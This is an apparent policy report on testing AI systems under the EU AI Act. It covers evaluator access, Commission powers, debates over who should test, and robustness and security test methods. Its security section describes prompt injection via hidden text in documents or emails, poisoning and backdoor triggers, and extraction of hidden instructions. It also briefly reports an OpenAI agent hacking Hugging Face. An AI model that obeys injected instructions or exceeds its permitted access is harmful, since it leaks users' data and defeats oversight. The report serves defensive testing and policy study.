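The code promises evaluators "adequate" access, and what counts as adequate depends on the test. It can include access to the model's internal calculations, the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, evaluators may learn only that the model refuses a dangerous question, and not whether an attacker who gets past the refusal might obtain a useful answer. Evaluators should also get background information, computing power and engineering support.

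The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train the model on them. In practice, external evaluators of advanced models have often had only limited access.

After release, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than a reference model are also exempt from this requirement. Providers also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential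 user data. A provider can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings.

#### What the results can change

The provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, so an unfavourable result does not in itself stop a release. Evaluators under the code have no power comparable to a notified body's power to refuse a certificate. In its Model Report, the provider explains whether and how the evaluators influenced its decision. The provider gives the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report.

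The code asks for less outside checking of the provider's defences against theft. Those defences must hold against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But the code calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider judges its own expertise. The code requires none of these defences for a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

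#### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk, so it covers fewer companies than have signed it.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He could have cited the code's rule on external evaluators, since Article 55 of the act does not mention them. Of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google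 DeepMind and xAI are covered by a signature, while Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

A provider can therefore refuse external evaluators by not signing the code. Article 55 still binds it, and it must then convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Evaluations by the Commission

A provider cannot lawfully refuse a test that the European Commission orders. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. For models with systemic risk, the Office may also investigate the risks themselves, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. In both cases, it must first consult the European AI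 Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators try.

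The Commission chooses the experts through an open call, from the scientific panel or by public procurement. To judge their independence, it considers shared owners, managers and staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because much of the experience in testing these models comes from working with the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop makes clear that these rules are separate from the criteria for evaluators under the code.

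A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. But the Commission does not have to evaluate any model, and developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing one.

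The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risk management with the companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reserves the formal powers for cases where those talks are not enough.

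The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Several incidents had increased the pressure on the Commission to do more. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36, which is few for keeping up with the world's largest AI companies.

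On 11 September, in reply to a journalist's question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU also had access to Anthropic's most powerful model, after a three-month delay (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*). Companies can grant access voluntarily, so the access does not prove that the Commission used Article 92.

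In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first real test of enforcement. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission had apparently not announced a formal evaluation under Article 92 by early December.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

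In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, so in principle a developer can refuse.

Refusing may still be risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Developers in the EU can read the rules under which the Commission may demand access, but the US administration was still refusing to release information about its framework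 in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government but has no statutory power to demand access to a model. It tests by agreement with developers, who can legally refuse. Its funding comes from the government rather than from the developers. It seems to meet the Code of Practice's definition of independence, and a company that has signed the code might be able to count the institute's tests as its external evaluation.

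## Three views on who should test AI systems

The EU's rules on outside testing are a compromise that satisfies few of the groups that argued over them. Industry associations mostly want to keep self-assessment and lighten the duties that go with it. Testing companies and some consumer and civil-society groups want independent bodies to examine more systems before sale. Some legal scholars and AI auditors doubt that commercial certifiers are suited to the work, and would give more of it to public institutes or specialists.

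The camps overlap. Kilian (2024) gave evidence to the German parliament, in *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*, both as a board member of the KI Bundesverband, which represents AI companies, and as chief executive of CertifAI, which tests AI systems.

### Providers should test their own systems

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it argued in the accompanying memorandum that internal checks by the provider, followed by strong enforcement, would suit most of the listed uses. It said the field was changing quickly and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". The legislators kept this reasoning in the preamble to the final Act. They considered outside assessment important for complex and risky systems, but professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and hiring or credit software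 carries different risks. An experienced lift engineer, for example, may not know how a ranking program treats applicants with a gap in their CV.

The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This part of the case weakens as certifiers gain experience with AI.

Supporters also have more lasting arguments. A system's developers know it better than anyone outside the company. The team behind a CV-screening tool knows which training data it discarded and why, which repairs broke something else, and what customers complained about last month. An outside assessor has limited time and a file of documents that the same team wrote. If the assessor depends on the provider for most of the facts, the assessment may add a fee and a delay but little knowledge. The Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems during development, when flaws are cheapest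 to fix.

Software also changes faster than the products for which lawmakers created notified bodies. A pressure vessel leaves the factory in its final form, while a recruitment company may update its program every week and replace the underlying language model twice a year. After a substantial modification, a provider that depends on an outside body has to wait for a new assessment, so it may put off improvements. This argument is weaker for routine security patches, which will rarely alter a system's purpose or its compliance with the law.

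Supporters also argue that self-assessment does not depend on blind trust. In their view, a company has good reason to test properly if a defective product could cost it far more than it saves by skipping tests. A company whose system does not comply can lose the right to sell it and be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes software manufacturers liable for injuries and property damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless.

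The threat of liability puts the least pressure on providers of hiring, education and credit software, which are among the systems that the Act leaves to self-assessment. A patient whose cancer a defective program missed can claim compensation under the directive, but a job applicant whom a program wrongly ranked last usually cannot, because the directive does not cover lost opportunities. The applicant may have a claim under discrimination law, but first has to suspect that something went wrong. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

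Industry associations raised cost more than any other argument in 2026, while the EU was amending the Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) called for legal certainty, predictable timelines and workable obligations, and said industrial AI "must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk". It warned that the Commission's proposal could add complexity unless legislators adjusted it. The KI Bundesverband's submission (KIBV, 2026) welcomed the plan to make the start of the high-risk rules conditional, but objected that the Act's support for innovation had originally left out companies that had just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. Neither association argues specifically about notified bodies, but a compulsory outside check would add to the costs and delays they complain about.

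The European Parliament and Council of the European Union accepted much of this. In the July amendment, they allowed all small and medium-sized firms to use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to the smallest firms. They also asked the Commission to order standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law, so that manufacturers need not test and document the same thing twice.

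Makers of machinery and medical devices make a narrower version of the argument. They object to a second set of rules on top of their own product laws, but they do not ask to abolish the checks that notified bodies already carry out where those laws require them. The body that examines a surgical robot already checks whether it could injure a patient, so a medical-device law with suitable AI provisions might be enough. Parliament and the Council followed this reasoning for machinery, where they saw a risk of overlap between the two laws.

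The legislators replied to this argument in the preamble to the same amendment. They wrote that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, including bias, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. If they are right, manufacturers that have to meet both sets of requirements do some extra work, but it adds safety. Much depends on whether each product law covers these risks, which may well differ between a surgical robot and a toy.

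### Accredited bodies should test more systems before sale

The TÜV-Verband made its fullest case for outside testing in *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (July 2023), while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Act. It called for a notified body to certify every high-risk system, including the hiring, education and credit software that providers now assess themselves. It argued that only an independent check can rule out the provider's conflict of interest. For example, a company might discover a week before launch that its exam-grading program gives lower marks to students with foreign names. A delay would be costly for the company but not for an outside examiner, so the company has more reason to read the results optimistically.

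The TÜV-Verband also argued for consistency with EU rules for dangerous products, which have long required assessment by a notified body. The association considers this requirement a core pillar of the system. The AI Act applies the EU's strictest product rules to high-risk uses of software, but in most cases it lets providers assess their own compliance.

The TÜV organisations would earn fees from such a rule, and they are open about their interest. In the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026) lists the association as a trade body. The association's entry on the July amendment, Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), describes lobbying from the viewpoint of conformity assessment bodies, for clear rules on designating them and on testing general-purpose AI, among other things. Dekra, a competitor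 of the TÜV companies, filed an entry with the same title in June 2026.

Parliament wanted developers of foundation models, now usually called general-purpose models, to assess these models internally because conformity assessment bodies had no experience with them. In 2023 the TÜV-Verband conceded that comprehensive testing tools did not exist, but pointed out that developers lacked them too, because nobody had yet written the legal and technical requirements to test against. It wanted the choice of assessment procedure to depend only on how dangerous a model is, with a transition period in which standards organisations and testing bodies could develop the methods. This is a good reply to the claim that certifiers are uniquely unprepared, but it does not show that they would catch up with the developers, who build and test such models every day.

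The TÜV-Verband also wanted to close what it saw as two ways around the outside check. Parliament's draft let a provider argue that a system on the high-risk list was not high-risk, which the association called a back door. It also considered the rule on products too narrow and asked for a legal duty to review the older product laws for dangers that AI adds. Jacobs and colleagues, whose employer accredits testing bodies but does not sell tests, later criticised the product rule too.

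Supporters of outside checks argue that they are only worthwhile if the assessor can look inside the system. The TÜV-Verband wanted notified bodies to have broad access to source code and to training and validation data. It saw no reason for the limits proposed by Parliament and the Council, because notified bodies already have strict duties to protect trade secrets. TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) warned against assessments of risky AI based only on reading documents. In TÜV AUSTRIA's *EU AI Act*, its AI specialist Thomas Doms wanted a statistical test of how well the system works to be the "indispensable and binding core" of every conformity assessment.

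Under Doms's proposal, the provider defines the intended use precisely enough for a tester to draw random cases from it. A minimum level of performance is set according to the risk, and the tester then tries the system on an independent random sample. For a program that reads X-rays, the definition would have to specify which patients, machines and hospitals the program is for, and the sample would have to come from them, not from the provider's own collection. This answers part of the complaint that an outsider merely rereads the provider's file, because the tester brings new evidence.

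The TÜV-Verband did not dispute the cost of certification, and suggested public funding for start-ups and smaller firms. It also argued that safe products win customers' trust and sell faster, so "AI Made in Europe" could become a mark of quality. This trust would benefit a careful company that cannot otherwise prove it is more careful than its rivals, but also a careless company that managed to pass.

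Groups that do not sell tests share parts of this view. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for relying too much on companies' self-assessments. In March 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, joined the TÜV-Verband, Dekra and six other organisations in publishing an open letter, *Offener Brief* (2026), against moving high-risk products out of the AI Act's common rules. The signatories argued that the laws on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment contain no requirements specific to AI, and that even those on medical devices and machinery neglect robustness and data quality. They warned that legislators would have to add such requirements to each law separately, with no guarantee of when or whether they would finish, and that companies would face different standards and test procedures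 under each. The letter thus uses industry's argument about bureaucracy to defend common rules for AI, but it does not ask for a notified body in every case.

KAN (2026), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, took a similar position. It wanted to keep strict requirements, because technical safeguards should come before protective equipment or instructions to workers, and it welcomed the proposal to include quality management in product assessment. Assessment can become stricter if the bodies that already do it examine systems better, without more systems being sent to them.

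#### The white paper on frontier AI

In September 2026, after several security incidents with new models, the TÜV organisations extended their demand to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. According to *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), they thought it was not enough to involve testers only during development. A developer can still change a model after the testers have left. On 21 September the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests before such models enter the market. Public authorities, or independent testing organisations with a public mandate, could carry out the tests. The association also asked for more resources for the AI Office and for Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin.

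*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper from TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab, turned this into a broader plan. It calls for independent tests, for Germany and Europe to have their own testing expertise, and for an internationally binding safety framework. *Frontier-KI*, in the German trade magazine *manage it*, describes the plan's main elements. Evaluators would assess a model during development, before release and in operation. They would consider together what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and the conditions in which people use it.

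Under the plan, general evaluators would work with testing organisations that know the sector when assessing AI in industrial plants, transport and energy supply. Suppose a company lets an AI agent adjust valves in a chemical plant. A specialist in language models can measure how often the agent misunderstands an instruction, but someone who knows the plant has to judge which misunderstandings would only waste steam and which would burst a pipe. The TÜV companies have inspected pressure equipment for 150 years, and this industrial expertise is the most persuasive part of their case for a role in frontier AI. It is a weaker reason for them to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

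The white paper also appeals to sovereignty. Developers outside Europe build most of the frontier models that Europeans use, and the paper argues that Europe should be able to assess the risks itself instead of relying on the developers' safety statements. Either a public institute or testing companies could give Europe that ability, and the TÜV-Verband's request for funding for the Berlin institute suggests that it expects both to take part.

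### Public institutes or specialist evaluators should test

Critics of commercial certification first ask whose decision it is. In *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2024), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung object that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. They are also sceptical of using a product-safety model to protect fundamental rights. They mainly criticise self-assessment, and on that point they are closer to the TÜV-Verband than to industry, but their reasoning also raises a difficulty for private certifiers.

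The inspector and the owner of a boiler agree that it must not explode. There is no such agreement about how much more often an exam-grading program may err with dyslexic pupils than with others. A test can measure the difference, but deciding how much is acceptable is a political judgement about other people's rights. The pupils have no part in the contract between the provider and the certifier, so on this view the decision belongs with a body that answers to the public.

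Defenders of certification reply that certifiers do not make such decisions and only apply standards. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had already argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would take place in the European standards organisations, which are private bodies. A private committee chooses any threshold that a standard gives, and the provider or the certifier has to choose one if the standard gives none. The decision is therefore delegated twice, and adding a certifier does not bring it closer to an elected legislature.

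Certifiers may also disagree with one another. TÜV AUSTRIA warned in 2023 that, under the draft definition of representative data, different organisations could assess AI systems differently, and it wanted better rules. A critic would add that a provider can ordinarily choose its notified body, which gives it a reason to look for the most lenient one. A single public tester would at least apply the same interpretation to everyone.

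The AI Act already involves public authorities in assessing a few systems, such as biometric systems for the police. In the July amendment, the European Parliament and Council called for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Supporters of public testing would go further and set up public institutes to test systems themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does for frontier models.

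A public institute has several advantages as a tester of AI systems. It does not depend on developers for repeat business. A government can show the institute's staff secret intelligence about how hostile states or terrorists might misuse a model, which it would hesitate to share with a commercial laboratory. If the law allows it, the institute can demand access that a contractor would have to negotiate. When the institute makes a mistake, members of parliament can question the minister in charge.

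Other critics care more about whether the tester is skilled at testing AI than about whether it is public. Certifiers are traditionally good at applying a settled procedure consistently, but an attacker who wants a chatbot to reveal dangerous information does not follow a procedure. The best defence is a tester who invents new attacks, which specialist evaluators do full time, on many models. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only type questions and read answers will miss problems. Access to a model's inner workings allows stronger attacks, and information about how the developer built the model shows auditors where to look. Using this access takes expertise, and supporters of specialist auditors doubt that a traditional inspection company has enough people with it.

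Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues would want more than skilled auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), they compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and found large differences in how auditors are selected, paid and given access. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI companies to account, and that much depends on these arrangements. They suggested an oversight board for auditors and a national system for reporting harm from AI. They might accept a private auditor whom a public board approves and supervises, but might object to one who needs the audited company's goodwill to get access.

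The TÜV-Verband's September proposal comes close to this position. Under a public mandate, a testing organisation could work for the authority instead of the developer, and the authority could select it and receive its report. Much of the dispute would then be about whether a TÜV company or a specialist laboratory is better at the particular test, which a public tender might settle. In 2023 the association still wanted notified bodies to test the most critical foundation models under ordinary product law, where the provider generally chooses and pays the body.

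Public testing has its own weaknesses. A government may be a customer of the company it examines, or may want a national champion to succeed, and it can use a safety test to gain leverage in a trade dispute. A small institute might test a dozen frontier models a year but could hardly examine every CV-screening tool, diagnostic program and credit-scoring system on the European market. Specialist evaluators also face commercial pressure. Some are paid by the developers whose models they test, and even those with independent funding may need the developers' permission to access an unreleased model.

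### Three questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how long to delay a useful product for a safety check. But each camp also relies on factual assumptions, and evidence could change some minds.

The case for testing AI systems before sale, whoever does it, depends on how well the results predict behaviour in use. If systems that pass usually behave well, compulsory testing could prevent a good deal of harm. But a system's behaviour may change with each update or with unfamiliar users. In that case, a certificate could give buyers unwarranted confidence, and the money spent on testing might do more good in market surveillance.

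It also matters whether enough competent bodies exist. The TÜV-Verband expects testing bodies to learn during a transition period, and the case for public institutes depends on governments hiring people whom AI companies also want. Requiring a handful of qualified testers to assess thousands of systems would produce long queues or superficial tests.

The TÜV-Verband's argument about conflicts of interest assumes that a testing company can take a provider's money and still refuse it a certificate. Critics of commercial certification suspect that the fear of losing a customer affects the tester's judgement. If they are right, sending more systems to notified bodies would do little good unless someone other than the provider chose or paid the tester.

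## What robustness and security tests measure

Most results of AI system tests are numbers, such as the share of X-rays that a program reads correctly or the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. These numbers are easy to misread. The same program could read 95 per cent of ordinary X-rays correctly, 80 per cent of blurred ones, and almost none of those that an attacker has altered to mislead it. All three figures would be true, and the provider could advertise any of them as the program's accuracy.

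### Accuracy on fresh data

In the most basic test, the tester runs the system on data that was not used to develop it and counts the correct answers. The data must come from the conditions for which the provider built the system, which a draft standard on neural networks calls the system's "domain" (ISO, 2025). For an X-ray program, the domain might be chest images of adults from certain types of machine. Neural networks, which most current AI systems use, are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights.

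Fresh data can be hard to get. If a hospital supplies two images of the same patient, and one ends up in the training data and the other in the test data, the program may do well simply by recognising the patient. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) list such leakage and poorly defined domains among the common problems they met in audits for TÜV AUSTRIA.

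The tester also has to choose a sensible measure. If 1 per cent of patients have a tumour, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99 per cent accurate. Testers therefore usually report both the share of tumours a detection program finds and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

The sample size also limits what a test can show. Suppose the program reads 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays correctly. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, its true accuracy is between about 93 and 96 per cent. If only 40 of those images came from an older type of machine and the program read 38 of them correctly, it also scored 95 per cent on that group. But its true accuracy on images from the older machine could be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent, so a hospital that owns one learns very little from the test.

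An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of inputs. ISO gives the example of a speech recognition system that a developer designed for equal numbers of men and women, but that a customer uses with speakers who are 80 per cent men. If the system understands 96 per cent of men's sentences and 90 per cent of women's, its accuracy is 93 per cent with an equal mix, almost 95 per cent for this customer, and about 91 per cent for a customer whose speakers are 80 per cent women.

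### Accuracy under noise, faults and changed conditions

The tester can measure robustness by running the same accuracy test under normal and difficult conditions and reporting the drop. If the X-ray program's accuracy falls from 95 per cent on clear images to 88 per cent on blurred ones, the drop is seven percentage points.

Difficult conditions can fall inside or outside the system's domain. ISO's example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter and cheap microphones are within its domain because customers will sometimes have them, but Austrian German is outside it. The system doesn't have to work for Austrian speakers just because it is tested on them, but a buyer in Austria would want to know the result.

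The tester can also compare pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. For a program that ranks job applicants, the tester might swap two neighbouring letters in a CV and check whether the applicant's rank changes. The result is the share of pairs that fail. This method, called metamorphic testing, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it is especially useful when experts disagree about who the best applicant is. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a 2024 report from ETSI, a European standards organisation for digital technology, covers this method and differential testing, in which the tester gives several systems the same input and checks whether their outputs differ.

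A program can do well on accuracy and badly on stability, or the reverse. If a tester adds noise to 1,000 images, the noise might turn 50 correct answers into wrong ones and, by chance, 50 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy would be unchanged, but the program would have changed its answer on a tenth of the images. Conversely, a program that gives every applicant the same score passes every stability test but is useless.

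Real conditions also occur together, and a camera that works in rain and at dusk may fail in rain at dusk. ISO's draft therefore requires testers to measure each disturbance separately where possible, and then to test meaningful combinations. It also recommends checking a network again when a developer moves it to different hardware, because a small chip may calculate with fewer decimal places than the computer used for the original tests. If the system keeps learning after sale, the tester has to test each updated version on both the old and the new kinds of data, since the system can lose old skills as it gains new ones.

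Some systems are robust because they detect problems and refer them to a person. The tester then measures how reliably they detect problems and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose a scanner program flags 90 of 100 unreadable documents and misreads the other ten. That might be acceptable. But if the program also flags 5 per cent of readable documents, and an office receives 10,000 of those a day, staff will have to check 500 documents a day unnecessarily, and after a few weeks they may stop checking carefully.

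### Worst-case accuracy

Random noise is rarely the most damaging change to an image. To find the worst case, the tester limits the size of the change and searches for the most harmful one within that limit. The limit might be 8 of 255 brightness steps, lighter or darker, for each pixel, which most people would not notice. ISO's draft measures adversarial robustness this way, as the share of inputs the system gets wrong under a fixed maximum change.

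Testers usually search for harmful changes to an image using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. Some methods take one step in the harmful direction, while stronger ones take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. A successful search proves that the system is vulnerable on that image, but a failed search is weaker evidence that it is robust, because a better method might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a provider can get a misleadingly high figure by hiring an unskilled tester.

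An accuracy figure from a robustness test is also meaningless without the size of the permitted change. A program that keeps 70 per cent accuracy when images are changed by up to two brightness steps may keep 10 per cent when the limit is eight. Limiting tests to small changes suits images better than text, because adding the word "not" to a medical report is a small edit that should change the answer.

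### Guaranteed robustness

A mathematical proof can set a lower limit on a network's robustness. ISO (2023) covers such "formal methods" in the second part of its series on neural networks. One method starts from every permitted change to an image and calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each of the network's internal values must lie. If the correct answer still scores highest with the least favourable values, no permitted change can make the network get that image wrong. The method can also find a counterexample, or end without a conclusion because the calculated ranges are too wide. Proofs become harder as networks grow.

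Suppose a program classifies 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. A tester finds changes that cause errors on 330 of these, leaving 620. Formal methods prove that none of the changes being tested for can cause an error on 480 of the 620. The program's worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore between 48 and 62 per cent, depending on whether such changes exist for the remaining 140.

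Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks, because it only needs the network's answers. For one image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Take the most frequent answer as the system's answer.

Let pA be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning answer stays the same as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the radius

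R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

A guarantee of 0.64 covers only small changes to an image. An attacker who stays within that limit and spreads the change evenly over a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels can alter each pixel by less than one of 255 brightness steps. An attacker who covers a square of 10 by 10 pixels with a marker, changing each pixel by 0.5, makes a total change of 5. The guarantee does not cover the marker attack, although it is probably the more realistic of the two.

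More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same. But noisier images are harder to classify, so pA tends to fall and the system makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The sample size also limits the radius, because the tester can only estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer on all of 100 copies, the tester can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.93, which gives a radius of about 0.75 at the same noise level. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to about 1.9. The guarantee covers only the voting procedure, so it does not apply if the provider sells the network without it, perhaps because running the network thousands of times per image takes too much computation.

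The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### What security testers look for

Security tests assume an attacker with a certain goal, abilities and knowledge of the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by these features and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting an AI cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which defines the main attacks.

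To check for data poisoning, a tester can trace where the training data came from, ask who was able to change it, and look for odd records. With the provider's help, the tester can also add a small, known share of manipulated records to a copy of the training data, train a trial version, and measure how far ordinary accuracy falls and how often the trial version does what the attacker wanted. A skilled attacker would leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone may not expose the attack. Retraining a large model is expensive, so testers may have to use a smaller version, which makes the result less certain. The draft's definition also includes data that a system looks up during use. If a company's chatbot answers from an internal wiki that every employee can edit, any employee could poison that data.

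Model poisoning affects ready-made components. A developer might download an image-recognition network from a public website and build it into a product, without knowing that someone has trained it to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. The tester can check the publisher's digital signature, but this only shows that nobody changed the file after the publisher signed it. The tester can also compare the component with others that do the same job, or search for a trigger that produces the same answer on very different inputs. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible five-word triggers.

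Adversarial inputs are the same altered images used in the worst-case test, but a security tester also considers what an attacker could do in practice. Someone trying to deceive a camera at a factory gate can't edit the pixels but can wear a printed pattern, which has to work from several angles and in changing light. The tester may also measure how quickly the operator notices an attack. The European draft calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them.

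Prompt injection affects systems that treat text as instructions, especially those built on large language models. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker hides it in material the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or a CV with hidden white text. A tester can check for this safely by placing a harmless instruction in a document, such as one to end the summary with a certain word, and counting how often the system follows it. The result may depend heavily on the instruction's wording, language and position in the document, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for others.

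Extraction attacks target secrets. The attacker may want personal data from the training set, a working copy of the model, or the hidden instructions that the provider gave it. Testers measure these risks in different ways:

- To see whether a model repeats its training data, the developer can insert invented records before training, and the tester then tries to get the model to reproduce them.
- To see whether an outsider can tell who was in the training data, the tester takes records of which the developer used half, and guesses which half each belongs to. A tester who is right half the time has learned nothing. The average can hide trouble, though: a method that is right 51 per cent of the time overall may be nearly certain about ten particular patients.
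- To see whether a competitor could copy the model, the tester trains an imitation on the model's answers and reports how often the two agree, and how many questions that took.

### Differences from a penetration test

In an ordinary penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its computers. They look for outdated software, weak passwords and badly configured servers. They report the vulnerabilities they find, the company fixes them, and the specialists check the repairs.

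An attacker may be able to exploit an AI system without breaking into it, as the applicant with the white text does through the official upload form. The weakness lies in what the model has learned, so there is often no line of code to correct. More training might reduce an attack's success rate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, but it might also create a new weakness. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time. A penetration tester could simply report a vulnerability, but someone testing these models has to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds.

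An AI system still needs a conventional security test, because someone who gets into the server can replace the whole model. CEN and CENELEC leave conventional security out of their draft standard and expect providers to apply other standards for it. A penetration test or a test of the model alone therefore covers only half of the problem.

#### Systems that act through tools

When an AI system can act, security tests focus more on what it does than on what it writes in its chat window. For example, an assistant that reads a manager's email, searches the company's files and sends replies could send the salary list to a stranger if it obeys an instruction hidden in an incoming message. To test for this, the tester builds a simulated office with invented mailboxes and files, sends in messages with hidden instructions, and checks whether the assistant sent out any information it shouldn't have.

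An assistant that refuses every task would get a perfect security score. The tester should therefore report both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of normal tasks that the assistant still completes. Suppose a new filter cuts successful attacks from 12 per cent to 1 per cent, but also cuts completed tasks from 90 per cent to 55 per cent. Many offices would switch the filter off, and the 1 per cent figure would no longer apply. Limits outside the model, such as a rule that a person must approve any message with an attachment, are also worth testing because they can hold even when an attacker has completely deceived the model.

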